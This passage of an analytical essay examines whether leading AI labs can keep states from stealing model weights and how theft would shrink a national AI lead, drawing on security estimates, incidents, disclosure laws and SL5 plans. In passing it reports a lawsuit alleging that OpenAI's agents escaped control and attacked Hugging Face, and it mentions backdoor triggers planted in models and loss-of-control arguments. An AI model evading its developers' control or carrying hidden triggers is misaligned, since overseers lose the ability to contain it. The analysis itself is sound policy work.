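| *Situational Awareness* | One to two years over China | 2: laboratories can't stop states and barely stop amateurs | 2: the lead shrinks to a month or two, or vanishes |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | None that depends on sole possession of the best models | 2: nobody can realistically keep out a superpower | 2: countries compete over chips and drones instead |
| *AI 2027* | About six months, as a forecast | 2: a company at SL3 can't stop China | 2: two to three months remain |
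| *America's AI Action Plan* | "Dominance", with no length | 1: recommends help against theft, but doesn't say which attackers the companies can't stop | At most 1: treats security as part of staying ahead, with no estimate of the loss |

Bowman would also get a 2 for stating the gap, because he says which states his bar leaves out. The last check fits his essay and Greenblatt's comments less well, because neither is mainly about one country's lead over another.

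The independent authors do far better than the companies on these two checks, but they risk very little by being candid. Aschenbrenner has no customers to alarm, and an attacker learns nothing about a particular company's defences from his essay. A more useful test is whether any of them offers a way to get the security that the plan needs.

Aschenbrenner's plan to secure the models depends on the government, which so far has published mostly advice and voluntary agreements. *AI 2027* also describes a way to secure them, but it begins only after the theft. Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months even with top-priority government support. A country that waited for a theft before starting would be exposed to another one for most of that time.

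Greenblatt thinks a company could reach SL5 largely by itself, by hiring people who used to do this work for governments and accepting a massive cost. He says cutting a model off from outside networks is simple in principle, but the company could no longer sell access to it. That rules out isolating most of a company's models. Isolation is more realistic for a model the company never meant to sell, such as the one Anthropic has decided not to release. The company would lose no customers, although its own researchers would work more slowly.

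Hendrycks and colleagues propose the most workable route because it is the least demanding. It requires roughly SL3, which a well-funded company can reach. That is still more than Anthropic has committed to, because Anthropic's standard doesn't cover employees with access to the weights, and an insider who wants to leak a model on principle may well be one of them.

A government that wanted SL5 sooner could let companies keep their most capable internal models in the data centres it plans for the military and intelligence agencies, which are supposed to withstand state attackers anyway. That would also give the government a good deal of control over those models, and a company might prefer to risk theft than to give up that control.

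## What outside evidence says about security at the labs

A company can describe its security frankly and still be wrong about it. Readers need outside evidence to check its account, but such evidence is scarce. It consists mostly of expert estimates, news reports of incidents, criminal cases and financial filings.

A company that names the attackers it defends against makes its security claims easier to disprove, which is one reason to give it credit for candour. Anthropic says its security programme is meant to protect its weights against most non-state attackers. If a criminal gang stole the weights, or a test team with a gang's resources showed that it could, that would count against the claim. OpenAI judged its safeguards for Astra sufficient without saying against whom, so little short of an actual theft could contradict that judgement.

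### Estimates of present levels

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She is better placed than most people to guess, because her task force works with the laboratories' own security engineers. But she called it her own estimation and didn't name any company's level, and the estimate is now 18 months old.

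The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, also thinks the companies are falling short and partly blames their incentives.

Two policy papers from 2026 give rough judgements of the whole industry. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3 on RAND's scale. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, doesn't use that scale but says most of these companies are vulnerable to "highly capable state and criminal actors". The papers don't quite agree, since SL3 is supposed to keep out even well-resourced criminals.

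*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newest estimate, from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

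Readers can partly check this estimate against Anthropic's own documents. RAND's SL3 covers employees who have access to the weights, but Anthropic's standard does not. A company that did only what Anthropic's standard requires would therefore fall a little short of SL3, which is about where the newspaper's sources put Anthropic. This makes the estimate more believable. But the reviewers apparently couldn't look inside the company and may have based the estimate on the same documents, in which case the agreement is very little evidence for it.

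The estimate is more informative about OpenAI, which hasn't published a security level. It is somewhat higher than the earlier guess on the Effective Altruism Forum, which put OpenAI slightly above SL2. OpenAI may have improved since then, or the two sets of outsiders may have guessed differently. The newspaper's ratings don't cover Google DeepMind.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives the same ratings as Faisal, but both articles take them from the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source. Outside evidence can also become outdated. A proposal for a national security effort, published by the think tank IFP, criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, but Google has since raised that recommendation to level 2+.

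These estimates are all partly guesses, and the most recent is the best supported. None puts a leading laboratory fully at SL4, the first level meant to stop states. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers.

### What the companies are visibly doing

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays another Financial Times report, this one on security measures at the labs. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company develops its most advanced AI.

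These measures show that the companies take spies seriously, but a reader can't infer a security level from them. A company with good defences might hire twenty former intelligence officers, and so might one that had just discovered its defences were inadequate.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is slightly better evidence, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic says it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warns that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. The warning is weak evidence by itself, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in these filings. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence, because it describes something that has already happened.

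Authorised attacks can also reveal weaknesses. In September 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that people had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's systems as part of a bug-hunting programme. A break-in like this shows that attackers could get into the company's systems, but not that they could reach the model weights. Inviting such tests gives a company a chance to fix weaknesses, but it may also make the company look worse in the news than one that doesn't invite them.

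### Incidents that became public

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two break-ins, one at OpenAI and one involving Anthropic. Thiergart mentions a theft at Google, and the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) covers the most recent case.

| Incident | Were weights taken? | Who did it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
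| 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages | None reported; the hacker got private information about the company's technology | A hacker whom nobody has publicly identified | Press reports about a year later |
| Theft of AI trade secrets from Google | None reported; the thief took more than 500 documents, described as being about chip design | A Google engineer, since convicted | A criminal prosecution |
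| April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview | None reported; the group reached the model | Unauthorised users, through access given to an outside contractor | Reports of the breach |
| October 2026 discovery of a recording device at OpenAI | No; such a device records conversations | An OpenAI engineer, according to the charge | The engineer's arrest |

None of these incidents is a known theft of weights or proof that a state could steal them. In three of the four, though, the way in was someone with legitimate access: an employee at Google, an employee at OpenAI and a contractor with access to Anthropic's model. Companies whose security standards exclude some insiders as a threat are leaving out the kind of person most often involved in the public cases. Four incidents are too few to show that insiders are the biggest danger, especially because a company may find it easier to catch an employee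 than a foreign intelligence service.

The Mythos incident happened on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited group. Someone who gains access this way can use the model and could try to distil it, but only until Anthropic closes the account. The incident is better evidence of how hard it is to control a model once other organisations have access to it than of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

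Court cases may produce better evidence, because they can force a company to hand over internal records. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state has sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. The lawsuit is about containing AI systems rather than stopping thieves, but both problems involve what can leave a company's research environment.

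### Allegations against China

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have been publicly caught stealing a leading American developer's weights. In September, US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), but the dispute was about distillation rather than stolen weights. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China dismissed the claim that its developers extract capabilities from American models.

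A reader who sees "theft" in a story about AI should check what was taken. Evidence of large-scale distillation shows that Chinese developers want American models, but not that anyone has stolen weights.

States also have new reasons to steal from the labs. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US government disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. A government might want those findings even more than the models that helped produce them, and the companies have to protect both.

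### Why the lack of reported thefts proves little

A developer that notices a theft may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about the intrusion in 2023. Governments also keep many discoveries about foreign spies secret.

The Washington Times (2024) reported a story from Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which a security official at a leading laboratory supposedly told a colleague not to worry about Chinese theft because no model resembling theirs had appeared in China. Harris heard this from an insider who was passing on someone else's conversation, so it is weak evidence about what any laboratory believed. But the reasoning attributed to the official is clearly bad, because an intelligence service that stole a model could use it privately for hacking or research and would have little reason to enter it in a public ranking.

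The absence of public reports of a theft is more reassuring if the public would probably have heard about one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the public would know about a theft by now, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 26 per cent. If the chance of the public knowing were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret, which suggests that the first case is closer to reality.

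### What companies have to report

New laws should make a lab's silence about theft slightly more informative. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A rival government that copied a model to catch up in AI research would probably hurt nobody, at least at first, so the developer might not have to report the theft under that provision. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets anonymised yearly summaries.

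The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It asks signatories to tell regulators, normally within five days, about serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights. These reports don't automatically become public either. The law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would go further than California's, because developers would have to report any theft of weights, even if no one was hurt.

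Anthropic's listing in November may matter more for the public. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of Anthropic's best model would surely be material. However, the attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds, and theft by a foreign government is an obvious case for delay.

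All these duties begin only when a company knows that something has happened. An undetected theft would leave every developer in full compliance.

### How long stronger security would take

Better defences would make the estimates matter less, but the strongest ones take years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, comes from the task force that Thiergart co-leads. The group wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to do so within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart described a slightly tighter target of having the option within three years, and said the industry wasn't on track.

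The draft concentrates on what a company can't get at short notice, such as buildings, secure chips and a programme for vetting staff. A company at SL5 would develop its models on an isolated network and keep the weights in smaller, more tightly secured areas within it. It would physically limit how fast data could leave those areas, to prevent theft of the weights even if other protections fail.

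Reaching SL5 depends partly on other industries. The paper finds that today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 needs, and that companies must talk to chipmakers while a new chip is still being designed. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against states. If those links aren't safe, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

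Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which makes it more realistic than a plan written entirely by outsiders, but their help doesn't commit either company to adopting it. Mehta reports Rosen's view that the necessary measures, including isolated systems and tighter limits on employees' access, could slow AI development. Companies therefore have a reason to keep SL5 as an option for as long as possible without adopting it.

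*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal from IFP, calls for the government to lead a national effort over two to three years. Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because each bears only part of the harm from a theft and will fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. Nevo thinks the country would still be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if national security depended on it tomorrow.

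Nevo wants the government to pay for research on secure hardware and software, help screen employees, and build small prototype facilities before full-scale ones, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners. Nevo also wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods of a capable state, and to make sure that companies fix the weaknesses the agencies find. These exercises would produce the missing evidence, and even a one-line public result, such as "the team did not reach the weights", would be more informative than any estimate published so far.

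### Security dates and research dates

The table sets these security plans beside forecasts for AI that can automate AI research, since a rival would especially want such a model.

| Forecast or plan | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest plausible date for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Early 2027 |
| Anthropic's deadline for most of its general security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
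| AI Futures Project's likely date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| OpenAI's expectation for automated researchers, as the SL5 draft reports it | By 2028 |
| SL5 task force's target for having the option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch |
| End of Nevo's national effort, if it began in January 2027 | Around the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 |

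If the SL5 option were ready on 1 January 2028 and a company chose it that day, it could reach SL5 by July 2028, well over a year after the earliest date Anthropic thinks its systems could automate research. If the option were ready at the end of 2029, the company would have to wait until mid-2030. A lead of 12 to 24 months could begin and end before then.

The forecasts could easily be wrong, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. If automated research arrives in 2030, the planned security might be ready in time. Capable AI could also help engineers build defences faster, though Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools sooner than defenders, who usually need approvals and testing first.

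The prototype facilities may be the most useful part of Nevo's proposal for the years before SL5 is ready. They would be large enough to run a model but not to train one from scratch. A company that discovered after training that its new model was unusually dangerous or valuable could move it there in an emergency. But the weights would have been on the company's ordinary systems until then, and a state might already have copied them.

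## Whether leaving theft out of a lead strategy is a flaw

A lead strategy can run to many pages without mentioning theft, even though outside estimates suggest that the leading developers couldn't stop a state. Critics could argue that this is a flaw in the plan itself:

1. The plan works only if some countries or developers stay ahead of a capable state.
2. That state can steal the leader's model weights.
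3. A theft would remove much of the lead.
4. The plan therefore leaves out a condition of its own success.

People who write lead strategies usually supply the first premise themselves. The premise is strongest when they plan to use a specific amount of time, as in Amodei's example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, and weak when they only say they hope democracies will do well.

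The evidence that a state could steal the weights is good but indirect. Thiergart said in *Security* that the leading laboratories weren't protected against a state that made them a priority target, and nobody has published evidence that this has changed.

It is less obvious how much China wants to steal American models. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) calls China's incentives mixed. The Chinese government blocks American AI services. It may also worry that a foreign model contains its designers' political views or a hidden trigger, which researchers have shown they can plant with just 250 documents. A stolen model could contain both. Lohn thinks Chinese developers are mainly trying to spread cheap models, while American companies race to build the most capable ones.

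But he also thinks the incentives to steal are growing. The best models now give a real advantage in hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. AI companies also know of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which makes them more attractive targets.

Defenders of a lead strategy would also find it awkward to argue that China doesn't want the best models enough to steal them. If that were true, it would be hard to see why the United States should put so much effort into keeping them from China.

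Even if the premises are true, the conclusion needs some defence, because every plan depends on things it doesn't mention. An earthquake that destroyed the main chip factories could also ruin a lead in AI, and few people would fault a policy paper for leaving out earthquakes. Theft is different because a company knows more about its own defences than its readers do, and some of those readers work for governments that could help. Unlike an earthquake, theft also becomes more likely when there is a lead, because the lead gives rivals a reason to steal.

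### What a chance of theft does to an 18-month lead

A simple calculation shows how much theft could matter. Suppose a country expects to be 18 months ahead when it needs its lead. There is a 30 per cent chance that a rival steals its best model before then, and a theft would leave it four months ahead. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The expected lead is:

0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 4 = 13.8 months

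The country will be either 18 months ahead or four, so the average of 13.8 months makes the loss look more tolerable than it is. If the country's plan needs a year, it has a 70 per cent chance of working.

The table varies the inputs, with all leads in months.

| Case | Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Lead left after theft | Expected lead | Chance of at least a year's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
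| Original example | 18 | 30% | 4 | 13.8 | 70% |
| Better security | 18 | 10% | 4 | 16.6 | 90% |
| Longer lead | 24 | 30% | 4 | 18.0 | 70% |
| Longer lead, stronger motive to steal | 24 | 50% | 4 | 14.0 | 50% |
| Half of an 18-month lead survives | 18 | 30% | 9 | 15.3 | 70% |
| Half of a 24-month lead survives | 24 | 30% | 12 | 20.4 | 100% |

Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead from 18 to 24 months. That would raise the expected lead more than better security would, but it wouldn't improve the chance of having a year's lead if a theft still left only four months. If the longer lead also gave the rival a stronger motive to steal, raising the chance of theft to 50 per cent, the expected lead would be almost the same as in the original example and the plan would be more likely to fail. A government that looked only at the expected lead could spend heavily on chip controls without noticing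 the higher risk of failure.

The result also depends on how much time the plan needs. A plan that needed only three months would still have enough time after a theft in every row. A plan that needed a year would have enough only if half of a 24-month lead remained. In *AI 2027*, roughly half of the lead remains after the theft.

The calculation leaves out timing. A theft two years before the critical moment would matter less, because the leader would have built better models since. Repeated thefts would matter more. It also leaves out the chance that the leader doesn't notice the theft and slows down anyway.

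### The defence that chips matter more than weights

Whether leaving out theft is a flaw depends largely on how much of the lead would survive one. Someone defending a plan that doesn't mention theft can argue that a lead rests mainly on computing power, which a thief can't copy. Anthropic estimates in its 2028 paper that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China. A thief with far fewer chips would run far fewer copies of a stolen model. RAND argued in 2025 that China's limited computing power also restricts how many companies can work at the frontier and how many models they can train at once.

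The stolen model would also become outdated. Ord notes that better methods and cheaper computing had been cutting the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, the training cost a thief avoids by having a particular model halves every six months. Meanwhile, the leader would be using its larger stock of chips to build the next model.

Greenblatt makes a version of this argument in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, and he makes it while expecting thefts. He assumes that very capable AI comes soon and considers three kinds of model:

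- **AI that speeds up the work of AI researchers tenfold:** security is probably SL3 or lower, so a state that wants the model can easily steal it.
- **AI that outperforms the top human experts:** security is somewhat better, perhaps up to SL4, but a state probably steals the model anyway.
- **AI far beyond human ability:** he expects security to be good enough by then, partly because AI systems will have helped to improve it, though a state might make an unprecedented effort to steal the model.

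Greenblatt argues that export controls could preserve a lead after such thefts only if they covered chips for running models as well as chips for training them. A government that assumed nobody would steal a model might restrict only the chips needed for large training runs. China could then run a stolen model on the chips it was still allowed to buy.

The defence therefore gives authors good reason to think their plan could still work after a theft, but it doesn't justify leaving theft out. Someone who believes chips would preserve most of the lead can say so in two sentences, and readers can then judge whether the remaining months of lead are enough.

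### A stolen model that does research

A chip shortage limits a thief less if a few copies of the model would be enough. RAND points out that China can still put enough computing power into individual high-priority projects, which is how it trains competitive models. A government that stole a model for AI research or hacking could give that work priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability".

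Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, by contrast, overstates the threat of theft. It compares stealing the weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison goes too far because a stolen model needs chips for every task, while a duplicate bomb would have worked by itself.

The argument about chips is weakest for a model that can do AI research. Such a model is worth most to a country that is behind, because stealing it gives that country several months or years of progress at once and lets it work faster afterwards. Banerjee expects this could let the country overtake the leader.

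Leaving out theft is a particular problem for a plan that uses the lead to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is 18 months ahead and pauses for six months to work on safety. Without a theft, it would still be 12 months ahead afterwards.

If the rival steals the model on the day the pause begins, the two sides start level. The rival has few chips, so the model only doubles the speed of its research. By the end of the pause, it has still made 12 months of progress at the old pace, which puts it a year ahead. The leader may have 11 times as many chips, but it isn't using them to advance its own research during the pause.

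The leader might catch up quickly. If the same model makes the leader's research five times as fast because it has more chips, the leader would gain three months on the rival every month and catch up after four months. But by then the rival may have built a better research model. The leader would also have to race when it had hoped to be careful.

A stolen model that can replace researchers speeds up research a lot if a laboratory has plenty of chips but too few good researchers. It helps much less if experiments are already waiting for chips, because extra researchers would mostly make the queue longer. Anthropic treats chips as the constraint in its 2028 paper, which says that discovering better methods itself takes a lot of computing power. That makes theft less damaging, though Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion in the paper's main text.

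Ord's argument that stolen weights may lose value is also limited to the case where developers use their extra computing power mainly to let finished models think for longer. In his other scenario, they use it to train new models, and the effects are much less certain. His example of such training is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which played better by combining a network's quick judgement with a search many moves ahead. The developers then trained a new version to reach the same moves without the search, and repeated the process many times.

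If something similar works for research models, a thief could use a stolen model to build better ones. Each round still takes chips, so the leader could probably complete more rounds than the thief, but the thief wouldn't be limited to a model that was going out of date.

The premise that theft would remove much of the lead seems right for a plan that requires being well ahead in models at a particular time, especially if the plan includes a pause. It is much less certain for a plan that depends on using AI throughout the economy, because the number of copies matters more there.

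### Reasons for keeping quiet

A company might accept all this and still have reasons not to write about theft. Most obviously, details of its defences could help an attacker. That risk also justifies keeping a sudden, serious weakness secret until the company has fixed it.

This doesn't justify leaving out the gap, because a capable state would learn little from its disclosure. Anthropic had disclosed its gap before the 2028 paper came out. The defence is somewhat stronger for OpenAI, which hasn't published a level, but OpenAI could still describe the gap in general terms.

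Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, distinguishes between disclosing such information to the public, to the government and to an independent auditor, who could work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. Toner leads the research centre at Georgetown University where Lohn works, and she used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Toner's examples are mostly about safety, but the same division works for theft. The public could learn which attackers a company can't stop and how a theft would affect the lead. The government could learn the current security level, and an auditor could see the weaknesses. Toner also points out that spies can already look for commercially sensitive information inside the companies. So keeping it from the public may protect it less than a company hopes.

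Another defence is that a strategy paper and a security policy have different readers. A minister deciding on export controls doesn't need to know how many engineers must approve access to the weights, but does need to know whether theft could erase the lead those controls are supposed to protect. A short paragraph in the strategy paper, with a link to the security policy, would be enough.

A strategy paper might also concentrate on distillation for a good reason. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation gets around the defences companies have bought to protect their weights. It also uses American computing power to produce the training data, which leaves Chinese developers more of their own for other work. A government could act against distillation even if every laboratory were perfectly secure.

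Distillation can't copy a whole model, and Toner says the public evidence doesn't show how much it has helped Chinese developers. She warns that focusing narrowly on it could draw attention and resources away from other threats. Her testimony shows that a policy document can address both distillation and theft. She covers distillation at length and still tells senators that the United States "cannot lead if adversaries have easy access to our best technology".

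Companies can also say that no company acting alone can stop a top state from stealing its models. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains why a company wouldn't try in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (his term for someone who thinks that protecting AI from the most capable states is impossible or not worth the delay). A company couldn't adopt strict security if it halved the company's speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He observes that some companies don't aspire to stop sophisticated attackers at all.

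Brundage still thinks companies can protect their best weights, because the files are enormous and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Researchers and customers can use a model without handling its weights. He compares the weights to the most valuable secret keys in internet security, which companies routinely keep safe even though billions of people depend on them. He wants governments to help pay for chips that protect weights while a model is running, and for designs that many companies could share. He is less hopeful about protecting research ideas, which someone can memorize and take elsewhere.

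One company can do only a limited amount to stop states from stealing its models, so it has good reason not to promise protection against them. That hardly justifies failing to mention the problem to a government, since on this argument only a government can solve it. Anthropic seems to have understood this in March 2025, when it included security at the laboratories in its requests to the White House.

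Each of these defences justifies leaving out details or declining to make a promise, but none justifies failing to mention the gap. Some companies may also fear that admitting it could alarm investors or make politicians question the point of chip controls if China can steal the models. That would explain the omission, but it would also mean that the admission might have changed readers' minds.

Leaving theft out is a flaw in a plan that asks governments to act for the sake of a lead of a certain length, but only a small one in a plan that claims very little about a lead. Either plan could include the risk of theft without changing its main recommendations, because chip controls may be worthwhile even if theft is likely.

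### Tegmark's objection to the race

Some critics would reject the plan even if no one could steal the weights. The best-known statement of this view is *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), in which Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against Amodei's proposed entente of democracies.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, and he thinks developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, he argues, China will too, and both will take risks with safety to win. The first side to build AGI would then lose control of it. He challenges anyone who disagrees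 to publish a plan for controlling such a system.

His alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to show that their systems met them. For AGI he wants numerical safety guarantees. He notes that companies already have to estimate the risk of a meltdown to get a nuclear reactor approved, and he puts that risk at below 0.0001 per cent a year. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they would have a reason to press other countries to adopt them.

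Supporters of a lead strategy can reply that a lead makes caution possible, because a country that is well ahead can stop and work on control. One commenter on the essay thought the disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule much more may accept a risky race. But winning helps only if the winner can control what it builds, and Tegmark doubts that it can.

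Theft isn't part of his argument, but it weakens the reply. The leader can't count on spending its lead on safety if a rival may have taken the model, which happens 30 per cent of the time in the original example. Theft also threatens his own proposal, since a thief could take a well-controlled model and use it to help build one that nobody controls. Countries that agreed to build only tool AI would still need to protect it from theft.

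*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the ChinAI newsletter, criticises the 2028 paper on different grounds. It compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma and says the company is unwilling to consider contrary evidence. That is harsh, and Anthropic does call its estimates of the current lead uncertain. But the complaint is easier to believe because the paper's main text omits Anthropic's own published doubts about security.

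### Security before speed

Others accept that the United States should lead but want it to secure its models first. Lohn tells Congress to be careful about what it gives up for AI, since the companies want energy, water, financial support and relief from regulation. He argues that the benefits shouldn't go to China, so Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect their technology "as a precondition to receiving our support". Toner asks only that Congress tell companies that security matters as much to American competitiveness as fast innovation does.

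The usual reply is that strong security slows work down. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post about what weak security means for catastrophic risk, warns that stopping states from stealing models would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. A country that waited for perfect protection might lose its lead even if nothing were stolen. The post also argues that the level of security matters even if a company can't stop the most capable attackers, so a government needn't choose between perfect security and none.

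A less familiar objection is that better security could make countries race harder. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the winner of a race won't stay ahead for long if the loser can steal its model. Secure weights would make winning more valuable and losing more frightening, so both sides would have more reason to hurry. The post presents this as a plausible side effect, without claiming that it is likely or that better security would do more harm than good.

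The argument is sound but incomplete, because easy theft can also speed up a race. A leader that discovers a rival has stolen its best model may rush to build a better one. It would also be odd for a plan meant to stay ahead to rely on theft to keep the peace.

Stronger protection might also lead to more determined attacks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging the West's leading AI projects into one. A merger would probably make it harder for China to steal the weights, but it might prompt China to try harder, or to slow American development by other means, such as blockading Taiwan. The United States might also find it politically harder to pause if it had set up the project to beat China.

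These objections count against demanding SL5 immediately, which no company could do, but much less against requirements that rise with a model's capabilities. Congress could, for example, offer ordinary support to a company that stops criminals and insiders, but require protection against routine state operations before helping to pay for a data centre meant for automated AI research. To apply such a rule, Congress would first have to find out which attackers each company can stop.
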